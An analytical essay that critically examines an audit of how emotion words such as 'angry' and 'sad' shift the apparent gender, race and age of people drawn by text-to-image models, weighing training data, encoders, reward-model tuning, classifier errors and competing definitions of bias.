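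Age might explain part of the male shift, but not all of it. In LAION-5B, women are over-represented among faces under 30 and men among those over 30, so a word that makes the generated people older could also produce more men. But "sad" moved only 13% of the audit's faces into older groups. Even if all of those faces had changed from women to men, the male share would have risen by 13 points, and it rose by 16. "Surprised" also produced more men, even though it made people younger.

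Errors by Emo-AffectNet could make the figures too high or too low. Random mistakes would make a real link look weaker. But because an angry expression resembles the structure of many male faces, the program might label some calm men as angry, which would inflate the 0.42.

### From faces to captions

Wei and colleagues cite this study as an analysis of "emotion-related captions", but it classified facial expressions and didn't examine captions. This matters because a prompt can only draw on what the model learned from words. A photograph of a shouting football coach counts as an angry face, but if the caption gives only his name and club, the model learns little from it about the word "angry". The model does learn something about "sad" from a picture captioned "sad man at a window", even if the man has his back to the camera.

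In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection of 400 million pictures. For each of several thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the pictures that had the word in their caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women.

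To compare these shares with a model's output, they had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generate 100 images of each kind of person from the prompt "A picture of a [category]". They added "person" after adjectives, so those prompts closely resemble emotion prompts. In a linear fit, the caption data explained 64% of the variation between words in the female share of the generated images for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.

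These percentages describe how well the captions predict which words lean towards women and which towards men. They do not mean that the data cause 64% of any particular word's lean. The fit was weaker for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, when the researchers used a word list with more general terms, including adjectives. They suggest that such words often occur in captions unrelated to people. "Angry" and "sad" may have the same problem, since a caption can mention an angry sea or a sad song.

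Girrbach and colleagues also scored how pleasant the captions were. Among the non-neutral captions, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. This difference may be a source of the unexplained shift toward men in images prompted with "sad" and "fearful". If "sad" were linked to men as strongly as negative captions are in general, the ratio of 33 to 21 would raise the audit's baseline to about 68% men, not far below the actual 74% for "sad" and 73% for "fearful". The same calculation for positive captions gives 54%, close to the 58% for "happy".

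The calculation is rough because it assumes that neutral captions are equally common for both sexes and that the audited models learned from similar data. It also gives 68% for "angry", so explaining the result for that word would require an additional link between anger and men. Still, it shows how a model could learn to associate unpleasant words in general with men, even though people associate sadness and fear with women.

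Captions do not explain the racial shift in the same way. Captions for White people were among the most positive, and those for Middle Eastern people were the most negative. Pictures whose captions contained words about crime showed White people 22% less often than expected, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people about three times as often. A model that learned these patterns should produce fewer White people for unpleasant words. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which did learn from LAION pictures, produced fewer White people for negative emotions in the study by Porikli and Porikli, but the audited models produced more.

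### Does the model exaggerate its data?

The gap between 75% and 95.4% for anger looks like bias amplification, which means that an association is stronger in a model's output than in its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed that such a gap can be misleading. They compared training pictures of 62 occupations with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation they calculated:

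amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. A positive result means the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures.

In their example, 25% of the engineers in the training pictures were women, but only 10% of the generated ones were. But many training captions state the person's gender, and the prompts do not. Among training pictures whose captions left gender out, and so most resembled the prompts, 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated pictures.

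This happens because caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Removing the captions that state a gender therefore removes more of the women. Seshadri and colleagues also selected the captions most similar to their prompts, and finally used the training captions themselves as prompts. The apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrank with each change:

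| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is misleadingly low, because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, it was 2.05 points, which is still small.

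The same effect could occur with emotions. Suppose 77% of the people in pictures captioned "angry" are men, and caption writers mention gender as often as they do for mechanics. Then men would make up 88% of the people in the pictures whose captions leave gender out. A model that matched that share exactly would come much closer to 95.4% without exaggerating anything. Measuring how much real amplification remains would require counting who appears in pictures captioned "angry" with no gender word.

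### Caption habits and stock photography

If caption writers mention gender mainly when it surprises them, the captions that leave it out will over-represent the gender writers expect for each emotion. Prompts with "angry" should then produce more men, but prompts with "sad" and "fearful" should produce more women, since writers would more often point out that a sad person is a man. Caption habits may therefore strengthen the shift toward men for "angry", but they should have worked against that shift for "sad" and "fearful". Writers might instead treat a man as the default person whatever the emotion. In that case "happy" should also produce more men, unless the default affects the neutral prompt equally, which would mean it explains none of the shifts.

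Stock photography may also explain the link. Agencies hire people to act out emotions and label the pictures so that customers can find them, so posed pictures may supply much of what a generator learns about a word like "fearful". The demographics of the people in them would reflect casting decisions, which may not match real behaviour or popular stereotypes. Several audited generators drew "fearful" people covering their faces with both hands, a staged gesture that is consistent with this explanation.

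This explanation could fit almost any result, but it can be tested by comparing the sources of the pictures. LAION lists each picture's web address, so researchers could check whether the people in pictures captioned "sad" differ between agency sites and the rest of the web. If casting is responsible, the excess of middle-aged White men should be concentrated in the agency pictures.

### The text encoder

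A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that guide the image model. Many generators use CLIP for this. The encoder could associate "sad" with men even if the image model did not.

Tests with occupations show that a text encoder can introduce demographic bias. *LightFair* (2025) measured bias in the text encoder and the image network for six occupations, and found that the encoder introduces a bias which the image network increases. *FAIRT2V* (2026) examined CLIP's encoding of 16 occupations in prompts that mentioned no gender. The encodings leaned towards one gender or the other, and stronger leanings were associated with larger gender shifts in generated videos. FLUX.1-dev uses CLIP together with a second encoder, T5. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) changes the demographics of its pictures by adjusting only the CLIP encoding, reasoning that CLIP carries overall attributes while T5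 handles details of the wording.

If the encoder causes the emotion effect, its encoding of "a sad person" should already be closer to "a sad man" than to "a sad woman", and this gap should be larger than the one for "a person" without the emotion word. Models with the same encoder should also respond similarly. Captions may also affect the output by biasing the encoder, which has its own training data. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, caption counts explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender leanings, depending on the pictures used to measure them. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the encoder's effect from that of the captions for Stable Diffusion, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data.

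An encoder that learned only from text might behave differently, since language models associate sadness with women. SANA and Qwen both use a language model to process the prompt, but "sad" changed SANA's demographic profile very little (a JS divergence of 0.07) and Qwen's considerably more (0.25). Using a language model evidently does not determine how an image model responds to the word.

Wei and colleagues regard training data as the most likely main cause, because Western and Chinese models show the same pattern even though their developers presumably used different data. They also say that the audit does not establish the mechanism. Similar results could equally come from shared components, such as a common text encoder or the programs that developers use to refine a model's output.

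### Preference tuning

After the main training, many developers tune an image model with a reward model, a program that scores pictures by what people are likely to prefer. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores favour certain groups. They began with random noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman for "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score, leaving the prompt and the image model unchanged.

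With a reward model called HPS, 89% of the pictures of non-White people changed to show White people. With another, ImageReward, 76% did, and more than 39% of the pictures of women changed to show men. Both models also gave White faces the highest scores when the prompt contained an unfavourable word such as "dishonest", and they scored White men above White women.

This resembles the audit's shift towards White men, but preference tuning can explain that shift only if it acts more strongly on unpleasant prompts. If a reward model gives images of White men higher scores for every prompt, tuning will also add White men to the neutral baseline, and comparing an emotion prompt with that baseline will remove most of the effect. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) cites earlier work showing that unpleasant expressions receive lower scores. Tuning could add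 more White men for prompts that ask for such expressions if this penalty is smaller for White men than for other people, but the experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test this.

Tuning also doesn't always add men. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, tuned a video model with several reward models and found that the direction of the gender shift depended on the reward model. If developers use different reward models, then under this explanation unpleasant words should add men in some systems and women in others.

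Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in 2022, before HPS and ImageReward, and already produced more men for negative emotions, so the male shift doesn't require this kind of tuning. Tuning could better explain the shift towards White people, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not show. But Fraser and colleagues found that the 2022 Stable Diffusion produced lighter skin for unfavourable words, so some of the racial effect may also predate tuning. Comparing the same model before and after tuning, with the same emotion prompts, would show what tuning adds.

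### The effect of any adjective

The specific emotion may matter less than the presence of any adjective, as Fraser and colleagues' results with trait words suggested for Stable Diffusion. "A person" is an unusually bare description, and a model may produce a narrow default for it, such as SANA's teenage girls or Hunyuan's mostly Asian faces. Adding any word could move the output away from that default.

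If this explanation is right, all six emotion words should change the output in the same direction. In the audit, the shares of Asian people, people under 20 and highly attractive faces fell with every word, including "happy", as expected. Gender does not fit this pattern, because "happy" did not change the male-coded share.

Testing an emotionally neutral adjective such as "seated" or "left-handed" would separate the effect of emotion from the effect of adding any adjective. If "a seated person" also produced fewer Asian people and fewer teenagers than "a person", the same changes under emotion words would have little to do with emotion. If it also produced more men, part of the increase in men under "sad" and "fearful" would not depend on a link between those emotions and men.

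## Could the measurement itself produce the shift?

All of these explanations assume that the audit by Wei and colleagues counted people correctly. But a program assigned each face its gender, race and age, and many of the faces were scowling, crying or smiling. If an angry expression made the program more likely to label a woman as a man, the male-coded share would rise even if the emotion word didn't change who the models drew. The result could also depend on which pictures the researchers discarded, which words they chose and how they tested the differences.

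### Expression and apparent gender

People sometimes mistake angry women for men. In *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* (2015), Bayet, Pascalis and colleagues showed adults 120 photographs of Caucasian and Chinese faces with angry, smiling or neutral expressions and the hair cropped out. Angry expressions made the adults more likely to answer "male", which led them to misclassify more of the women's faces. Children aged five and six had the same bias. Angry expressions resemble men's facial structure, as measurements in *Age and Gender Differences in Facial Attractiveness, but Not Emotion Resemblance* confirm, and this resemblance may contribute to the errors.

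Programs can make the same mistake, depending on which features they use. Bayet and colleagues trained several simple classifiers on their photographs. Three used measurements such as eyebrow thickness, and their error rates were 40 to 75 percentage points higher for angry women than for angry men. Six others used patterns across the whole picture and tended to make more errors on angry men. The researchers trained each classifier on at most 120 faces, so these figures are weak evidence about FairFace, the program in the audit. But they show that each classifier needs to be tested separately.

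The risk may also differ between emotions. Xia (2018), in *Which Facial Expressions Can Reveal Your Gender?*, found that programs recognise gender in 3D faces better when they train and test on the same expression. The changes in face shape caused by happiness and disgust revealed gender with considerable accuracy, while those caused by sadness and surprise revealed little.

In the audit's own check, which used 4,000 faces per emotion from prompts that also named a gender, race and age, FairFace correctly labelled the gender of practically all the men and 97% to 100% of the women. Its few errors would therefore inflate the male-coded share, but they were far too rare to explain the audit's results. If the models had generated the same mix of men and women as in the neutral baseline, FairFace would have had to label 89% of the women as men to produce the result for "angry", 78% for "disgusted",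 38% for "sad" and 37% for "fearful".

This test's main weakness is that it treats the demographic word in the prompt as the correct label. A prompt for an angry woman may produce long hair, make-up and other cues that make her gender easy to recognise whatever her expression. The audit's emotion prompts contain no such word, so they may produce more ambiguous faces and more errors. An error rate of 89% is still very unlikely, and a rate of 38% is unlikely too, though the test is weaker evidence against it.

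Wei and colleagues also compared FairFace with DeepFace and InsightFace on 40,000 generated faces. FairFace labelled gender correctly in 99.2% of them, DeepFace in 81.3%, and InsightFace in 77.5%. This supports the choice of FairFace, but they did not repeat the emotion analysis with the other two programs.

Human labels on the audit's own pictures would be a better test, especially if the raters did not know the prompts. The study by Porikli and Porikli, which used human labels, also found more men in images prompted with negative emotions. Human labels also have errors. Agreement on gender among the three annotators in the study by Fraser and colleagues ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the image generator, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on skin colour was only 0.54 to 0.64.

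These annotators could also label a face gender-neutral, but they saw few ambiguous faces. FairFace has only two gender labels, so each androgynous face adds to the male or female count, and the audit cannot show whether an emotion word produces more androgynous people.

### Expression and apparent age

The survey *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship* (2018) reports that expression significantly affects machine estimates of age. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* (Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, 2022) tested 21 age-estimation programs on pictures of 240 people, each photographed with a neutral expression and with a smile. Smiling added an average of 2.4 years to the programs' estimates for young adults and 1.1 years to those of human observers. The researchers attribute this to wrinkles around the eyes. An earlier study of human observers, *The effect of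 smiling on the perceived age* (Ganel and Goodale, 2021), found no such effect for the faces of older adults and, among middle-aged faces, found it only for men.

Other research suggests the opposite. Hass, Weston and Lim (2016), in *Be Happy Not Sad for Your Youth*, asked students to sort male faces into "young" and "old". The students called younger faces "old" more often when the faces looked sad, and older faces "young" more often when the faces looked happy. *Age of smile*, a cross-cultural replication study, suggests that the association between smiling and youth may come from a misconception. Participants in earlier experiments by Ganel and Goodale believed they had rated smiling faces as younger, but they had rated them as older.

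The finding about sad faces matters most for the audit, because "sad" also made the generated people look older. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale did not test unpleasant expressions, so their study does not show whether programs share this bias.

A rough calculation shows how large such an error would have to be. About 80% of the neutral faces looked 20 to 39. If their apparent ages were spread evenly over those 20 years, each year of overestimation would push another 4% of all faces past 40.

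| Emotion word | Rise in share aged 40 or over (percentage points) | Error needed to produce it (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 51 | 13 |
| Disgusted | 35 | 9 |
| Fearful | 15 | 4 |
| Sad | 13 | 3 |

An error of 13 years is implausible, but one of 3 or 4 years is not much larger than the effect of a smile on young faces. The errors needed to produce the shift would be larger if most of the neutral faces looked well under 40, but the audit's age groups are too broad to show whether they did.

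Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on 4,000 faces per emotion and found that it almost never confused young people with middle-aged ones. But prompts for young and middle-aged people may produce people who are clearly about 25 and about 50, so the test may include few who look close to 40, for whom a small error would change the age group. The prompt's age word is also an imprecise standard for checking FairFace's answers, since Kolors, SANA and FLUX produced "middle-aged" people who looked older than those from Qwen and Wan2.1.

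In the same test, FairFace sometimes labeled middle-aged people as 60 or older. If it did this to 9% of the middle-aged angry people, the error would account for everyone in the oldest group. The drop in teenagers is uncertain too, because generated teenagers and young adults often look alike.

Other known errors would make the measured age shift too small. Younger faces resemble angry expressions more than older faces do, so a program that confused expression with facial structure should estimate lower ages for angry people. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that both people and programs overestimate the age of young adults by about 4 years and underestimate that of old adults by about 5, which shrinks the measured difference between a younger group and an older one.

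### Race labels

To test whether people can tell the racial groups apart, Wei and colleagues asked 19 volunteers to label 300 generated faces. The volunteers' answers matched the race in the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. They often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, and labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern. These three groups also overlapped heavily in the numerical representation that FairFace uses to classify race.

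These results justify merging the three groups into "Others", but merging them hides any change within the category. If adding an emotion word led a model to generate Latino people instead of Indian people, the audit would show no difference. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, where negative emotions mainly added Latino people, the audit's categories would show only a rise in "Others".

FairFace labelled at most 2% of the Asian faces in the test as White for any emotion, so the fall in the Asian share does not come from this error. It was less accurate on White faces, labelling 80% of them correctly when they looked disgusted, 72% when they looked angry and 70% when they looked happy.

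Recognition errors could affect the finding that "happy" lowers the White share. For example, if FairFace recognised 80% of White faces under the neutral prompt but only 70% under "happy", the measured White share would fall from 49.0% to about 42.9%, close to the audit's 42.7%, even if the racial mix of the people generated stayed the same. A smaller drop in recognition would explain less of the change. Such errors would probably not explain why the Black share more than doubled, since FairFace separates Black and White faces clearly.

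If FairFace recognised only 80% of White faces in the audit, it could have labelled at most 80% of the disgusted people White without mislabelling people from other groups. It labelled 81.4% of them White, so either the audit's White faces were easier to recognise than the test faces, or FairFace labelled many people from other groups as White.

### Discarded pictures

Wei and colleagues discarded pictures that had no detectable face. These made up fewer than 0.5% of pictures on average under the neutral, happy and surprised prompts, but 29.1% of Wan2.1's pictures and 20.7% of SD3's under "fearful". If the models draw women with their hands over their faces more often than they draw men that way, discarding these pictures raises the male-coded share among those that remain.

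The discard rates limit how large this effect could be. On average, the researchers discarded 7.5% of the fearful pictures. If all of these showed women, the male-coded share would fall from 73.3% to about 66%, still 8 percentage points above the neutral baseline. Discarded pictures could therefore explain at most about half of the measured shift. The same assumption would lower the share only to 92% for "angry" and 72% for "sad".

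The other shifts for "fearful" remain under a similar test. If every discarded picture showed a person who was not White, the White share would still be 74%, compared with 49% in the baseline. If they all showed people under 40, the share aged 40 or over would still be 16%, twice the baseline. The separate results for Wan2.1 and SD3 are much less certain.

### Wording

The audit used one sentence template and compared only one pair of synonyms, "sad" and "unhappy". Wei and colleagues argue that because eight models show the same pattern, the findings don't depend on wording. But all eight received the same English sentences, so their agreement doesn't show that other sentences would have the same effect.

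The next table compares the effect of replacing "sad" with "unhappy" to the effect of adding "sad" to the neutral prompt. It gives the JS divergence for gender, race and age together.

| Model | "Sad" and "unhappy" | "Sad" and neutral |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proteus | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| SD3 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| SANA | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Hunyuan | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Wan2.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Qwen | 0.04 | 0.25 |
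| Kolors | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For FLUX, Proteus and SANA, the choice between two near-synonyms apparently changes the people more than the presence of the word "sad" does.

This comparison requires both columns to use the same scale. The comparison with neutral faces must use base 2, because it includes a value of 0.90 for Hunyuan under anger, and JS divergence cannot exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms. The paper doesn't give the base for the synonym figures. If they use natural logarithms, converting them to base 2 would raise them to 0.50 for FLUX, 0.30 for Proteus and 0.15 for SANA, making the difference between the columns even larger for these three models.

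The age groups may also differ between the columns. More than 600 of SANA's neutral faces looked like teenagers, while only 171 of the sad faces from all eight models looked under 20. That change alone implies a divergence of about 0.15 for SANA, so the 0.07 figure must come from data that merge teenagers with young adults. If the synonym comparison keeps the two groups separate, SANA's two figures are not comparable. FLUX and Proteus seem to generate few teenagers by default, so the problem affects them less.

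The people look older with either synonym in the prompt, and the synonyms differ mostly in how much older.

Wei and colleagues call the gender profiles for "sad" and "unhappy" nearly identical because their JS divergence averages only 0.011. But JS divergence can be small even when the gender split changes considerably. Across all models combined, the share of men rises from 57.6% in the baseline to 73.9% for "sad", yet the JS divergence is only 0.021. For a model that generates 74% men for "sad", a divergence of 0.011 would mean a difference of about 11 percentage points between "sad" and "unhappy". The difference would be smaller for models that generate almost only one gender. Wei and colleagues do not report the share of men for "unhappy", which would show the actual difference.

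The audit did not test synonyms for the other emotions, such as "furious" or "scared". It also did not test nouns other than "person", although Balestri found that changing the noun alone can reverse the gender split in GPT Image 1.5.

### Language

Wei and colleagues also ran the four Chinese models with Chinese prompts and present the results as evidence that their findings hold across languages. But they translated only the neutral prompt, so the test shows whom the models generate by default in Chinese, not whether the Chinese words for "angry" or "sad" change who appears.

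The gender and age profiles hardly changed for three of the models, but the female-coded share for Kolors fell from 46.2% in English to 0.3% in Chinese (95% confidence interval 0% to 0.7%), although the Chinese prompt did not specify a gender. Wei and colleagues suggest that Chinese captions may associate neutral words for people with men, or that attempts to balance the model's output may have worked better in English.

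An emotion word could therefore raise Kolors's male-coded share by up to 46 percentage points in English but by only 0.3 in Chinese. Even if the model had learned the same association between anger and men in both languages, it could show a large shift towards men in English and almost none in Chinese.

### Significance tests and random seeds

Wei and colleagues ran 192 tests, one for each combination of eight models, six emotions and four attributes (gender, race, age and attractiveness). After a correction for the number of tests, 180 of them were statistically significant. The paper gives this formula:

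χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the number of faces in category i under the emotion prompt, and Eᵢ is the number expected from the neutral prompt. The formula treats Eᵢ as exact, but Eᵢ is estimated from only 1,000 neutral faces and so has sampling error. Ignoring this error roughly doubles the average value of χ² when the emotion word has no effect. For gender, the corrected threshold is supposed to allow a false positive in about 1 of 3,800 tests, but with this formula it would allow one in about 1 of 100.

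The researchers do not seem to have used this formula for every result. Their results for gender, race and age across all models match a proper two-sample test, which allows for error in both samples, but those for attractiveness match the simpler formula. For disgust, that formula gives a χ² of 44,677, although the χ² from a two-sample test on 16,000 faces cannot exceed 16,000. The correct value is about 4,350, still far above any usual threshold, so the error matters only for borderline results among the 192 tests.

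With samples this large, statistical significance is a poor guide to the size or direction of an effect. For a model with an even gender split, a change of about 8 percentage points would pass the corrected threshold in a proper test. The tests also don't account for direction, so a shift toward women for "sad" would count as significant just as a shift toward men would.

The tests on all 8,000 faces are also limited because they treat the faces as one sample, although only eight models generated them. The tests provide strong evidence about the average across these eight models, but not about how another model would respond. A few of the eight could even account for the whole average effect.

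The JS divergences in the audit set a minimum on how many models contributed to the shift. A model's gender profile cannot change more than its combined profile of gender, race and age, so the divergence for the combined profile limits how far the model's male-coded share can have moved. Given these limits, at least four of the eight models must have shifted towards men for "sad", and at least three for "fearful".

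Wei and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of the random seeds, the numbers that determine the noise from which each picture starts. They write in one place that all experiments used a fixed seed of 1024, and in another that they fixed no seed. If every prompt started from the same series of noise patterns, the neutral and emotional pictures would form pairs, and a paired test would suit them better. Using the same noise would not create a shift towards men, but anyone trying to reproduce the audit exactly needs to know which account is correct.

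### Attractiveness scores

The attractiveness classifiers are less reliable than FairFace's gender labels. On real photographs with human ratings, the combined score was wrong for 22.7% of women and 9.3% of men, and for 24% of middle-aged people and 8% of young people.

Wei and colleagues argue that comparing emotional faces with neutral ones from the same group largely cancels such errors. But the errors cancel only if they don't depend on the expression, which the researchers did not test. Their check on generated faces compared "a very attractive person" with "a plain-looking person", without varying the emotion. The low scores for disgusted people may therefore come from the expression alone.

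It is also uncertain whether women's scores fall more than men's. Under disgust, the share with low scores rose by 48 percentage points among women and 39 among men. Wei and colleagues point out that the classifiers' errors on women tend to raise their scores. Of 257 photographs of women whom people had rated as medium, the classifiers rated 56 as high and 35 as low. But the share with low scores is unaffected when classifiers confuse medium with high. It changes when they confuse medium with low, which they did more often for women in both directions. They rated 13.6% of the medium women and 8.9% of the medium men as low, and 12 of 89 low-rated women and 10 of 142 low-rated men as medium. Under anger, the difference between women and men was less than 2 points and came from only four models.

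### Which findings survive

The findings differ in how much error they can withstand. The table below assesses them for the audit's eight models and English prompts.

| Finding | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Angry" and "disgusted" produce more men | Secure: FairFace would have to mislabel more than three quarters of the women |
| "Sad" and "fearful" produce more men | Probably real, but discarded fearful pictures and the choice of synonym could change the size |
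| "Angry" and "disgusted" produce older people | Probably real: expression would have to add about 9 to 13 years |
| "Sad" and "fearful" produce older people | Fragile: an error of 3 or 4 years might be enough |
| "Angry" produces more people over 60 | Fragile: FairFace sometimes labels middle-aged people as old |
| Unpleasant words and "surprised" produce more White people and fewer Asian people | Probably real: the changes are large, and FairFace rarely labels Asian people as White |
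| "Happy" produces fewer White people | Fragile: the change is small, and FairFace may miss more White faces when they look happy |
| "Disgusted" produces less attractive people | Uncertain: nobody has tested how the classifiers respond to a disgusted expression |

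## When does a match with a stereotype show that the model is biased?

In the audit by Wei and colleagues, "angry" raised the male-coded share to 95.4%, an increase far larger than labelling errors could explain. The shift matches the stereotype that anger is masculine. Whether it means the models are biased depends on the definition of bias, and researchers use at least four.

### Four meanings of bias

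Many audits call a model biased when the demographics of its output differ from a chosen reference distribution. *Ethical-Lens*, a paper on preventing misuse of open image models, defines bias as disproportionate representation of groups in generated images, such as far more male doctors than female ones. Dogan and colleagues instead use the word when a model reproduces a stereotyped link between a concept and a group. Seshadri and colleagues measured how much a model amplifies imbalances in its training data. "Bias" can also mean harm to people, for example when pictures change how viewers think about a group.

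The same output can be biased in one of these senses and not in another. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL from the prompt "a photo of a person". About 47% of the faces looked White, roughly four times the world share of 11% that Wei and colleagues estimate. But in a sample of 88,714 faces from the training data, 63% looked White, so the model had weakened the racial skew in its data. It had also added a gender skew, since 65% of the generated faces looked male while the training sample was evenly split. Many captions in that sample contained "man" or "woman" and the prompt did not, which may account for some of the gender difference.

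Harm is the hardest of the four to establish. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that many gave vague reasons for calling it harmful. It recommended that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way and to whom. This isn't obvious for "angry", because a shortage of angry women in the images may suggest that women's anger is abnormal but also spares women an unflattering portrayal.

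Correcting one kind of bias can worsen another. If the angry people matched the world population, about 8.4% would be Black women. Women of all races made up only 4.6% of the angry faces, so by this standard the models generate too few angry Black women. Generating more would also produce more pictures that fit the "angry Black woman" stereotype.

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach trace many disputes of this kind to measurement. Researchers cannot observe bias directly, so they infer it from something they can count, and they need evidence that the inference is valid. Here, they measure the share of male-coded faces and infer whether the model has learned to associate anger with men.

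### Five references for "an angry person"

The table compares the 95.4% with five possible references.

| Reference | Male share (%) | Gap to 95.4% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 45 |
| World population | 50.3 | 45 |
| Neutral baseline | 57.6 | 38 |
| Angry-looking faces in LAION-5B | About 77 | About 18 |
| People who actually show anger | Unknown | Unknown |

The result exceeds all four known references, but the gap with the training data is less than half the gap with the reference at the top of the table.

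Equal shares are a goal rather than a fact about the world, so they require no statistics, but they do require a choice of categories. AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of Stable Diffusion XL that generates six racial groups about equally often. For each picture, it picks at random from 12 separately tuned versions of the model, one for each combination of race and gender. Wei and colleagues merge three of those six groups into "Others", so in their categories the same output would be 50% "Others" and about 17% each White, Black and Asian.

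For gender, comparing the models with the world population gives almost the same answer as comparing them with equal shares. For age, surprisingly, all four unpleasant words make the models less biased by this measure. About 37% of the world's people are 40 or older, compared with only 8% of the neutral faces. The share of faces in that age group rises to 21% with "sad", 24% with "fearful" and 43% with "disgusted", all closer to the world figure. "Angry" overshoots it at 59% but is still closer than the neutral prompt.

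The world reference is less reliable for race, because no global statistics on race exist. Wei and colleagues assigned whole regions to racial groups and used census data to correct the figures for countries such as the United States. They put Latin America in "Others", so a Black Brazilian would count as "Others" in the reference, although FairFace might label the same person's face Black.

Whether a model seems racially biased also depends on the population it is compared with. About 90% of Hunyuan's neutral faces look Asian, which is far from the world's racial mix (a TVD of 0.64). But about 91% of China's people are Han Chinese, so these faces are close to the population a Chinese developer might have in mind. When the prompt includes "angry", Hunyuan's faces no longer match that population, because most of them do not look Asian.

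The neutral baseline is the best reference for judging whether the emotion word matters, but it is a poor standard of fairness because any default would count as fair, even that of Proteus, whose baseline images show 97% men.

The 77% figure for the training data assumes that 60% of all the faces are male. It would be 71% with the evenly split sample of AlDahoul and colleagues, and about 83% with DeepFace's labels, which put the male share above 70%. All three figures are well below 95.4%, though they describe angry-looking faces rather than pictures with "angry" in the caption.

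Image search is a convenient but imperfect substitute, because search engines rank their results and the top pictures may not represent the web as a whole. In the study by Porikli and Porikli, Google's results for negative emotions also skewed male, so part of the skew may already exist in the pictures people publish. Without percentages from the study, we can't tell whether 95.4% is more than a search for angry people would return.

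The last reference in the table matters most to anyone who defends the models as accurate. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, men would have to show anger about 21 times as often as women to make up 95.4% of angry people. The gap in smiling between men and women in school yearbooks, one of the clearest real differences in expression, is only about 45%. If men showed anger 45% more often than women, they would make up 59% of angry people.

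### Why a match is weak evidence

Bayes' rule gives the value of a match as evidence:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | learned stereotype) / P(match | other explanation)

If a model has learned that anger is masculine, "angry" should produce more men. It should also do so if the model generates more men for every unpleasant word, or for any adjective at all. When the stereotype and one of these alternatives both make a match almost certain, a match hardly changes the odds between them.

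Jacobs and Wallach call the relevant requirement discriminant validity, which means that a measure should not respond to properties other than the one it is meant to capture. A test for emotion stereotypes that gives the same result for unpleasantness in general fails this requirement. Control words can separate the explanations, because they predict different results for words other than "angry":

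| Word | Learned emotion stereotypes | Unpleasant words add men | Any adjective adds men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | More men | More men | More men |
| Sad | More women | More men | More men |
| Happy | More women | No change | More men |
| Proud | More men | No change | More men |
| Tired | No prediction | More men | More men |
| Seated | No prediction | No change | More men |

The audit included only the first three words. The results for those words fit the explanation based on unpleasantness, except that "angry" had a much larger effect than "sad".

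Control words need to be chosen carefully. "Tall" names no emotion, but men are taller than women on average, so it should produce more men even in a model with no general tendency to add them. "Tired" is more useful because it is unpleasant without naming one of the usual emotions. Any single word may have its own associations, so a list of 20 or 30 would be safer than one or two.

Some existing results come close to such a test. Porikli and Porikli also used prompts about beliefs. "Religious" is neither an emotion nor clearly unpleasant, but it produced 96% men in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100% in Flux-1, at least as many as the 95.4% for "angry" in the audit. "Democratic" produced only 66% men in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 100% in Flux-1. The samples were small and the models mostly different from those in the audit, but a share as high as that for "angry" is evidently not unusual for an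 adjective.

AlDahoul and colleagues included "parent" and "sibling" because neither word should favour one gender or race. White people were the most common group for both, as they were for "person". Without these comparisons, the White majority for "winner" and "intelligent" would look more specific to those words than it is. The same model generated mostly women for "beautiful", so adjectives do not always increase the share of men.

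### How easily some match appears

Two research teams found more men in images generated from prompts with negative emotion words, but they interpreted the result in opposite ways. Porikli and Porikli suggested that it may reflect a stereotype linking men with "anger, frustration, or distress". Wei and colleagues concluded that it departs from human stereotypes, which link sadness and fear with women. Both interpretations are possible because the researchers compared the result with different stereotypes.

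The more stereotypes there are to choose from, the likelier a match becomes. Suppose that each shift is equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the others. With k predictions, the chance of at least one match is:

P(at least one match) = 1 − (1/2)^k

A model with random shifts would match at least one of the four gender stereotypes that Wei and colleagues list 94% of the time. The research on emotion and facial structure supports 11 definite predictions about gender, age and race for the audit's six words, and the same model would match at least one of those more than 99.9% of the time. These figures are only a guide because the shifts are related, but they show why a single match is weak evidence of bias.

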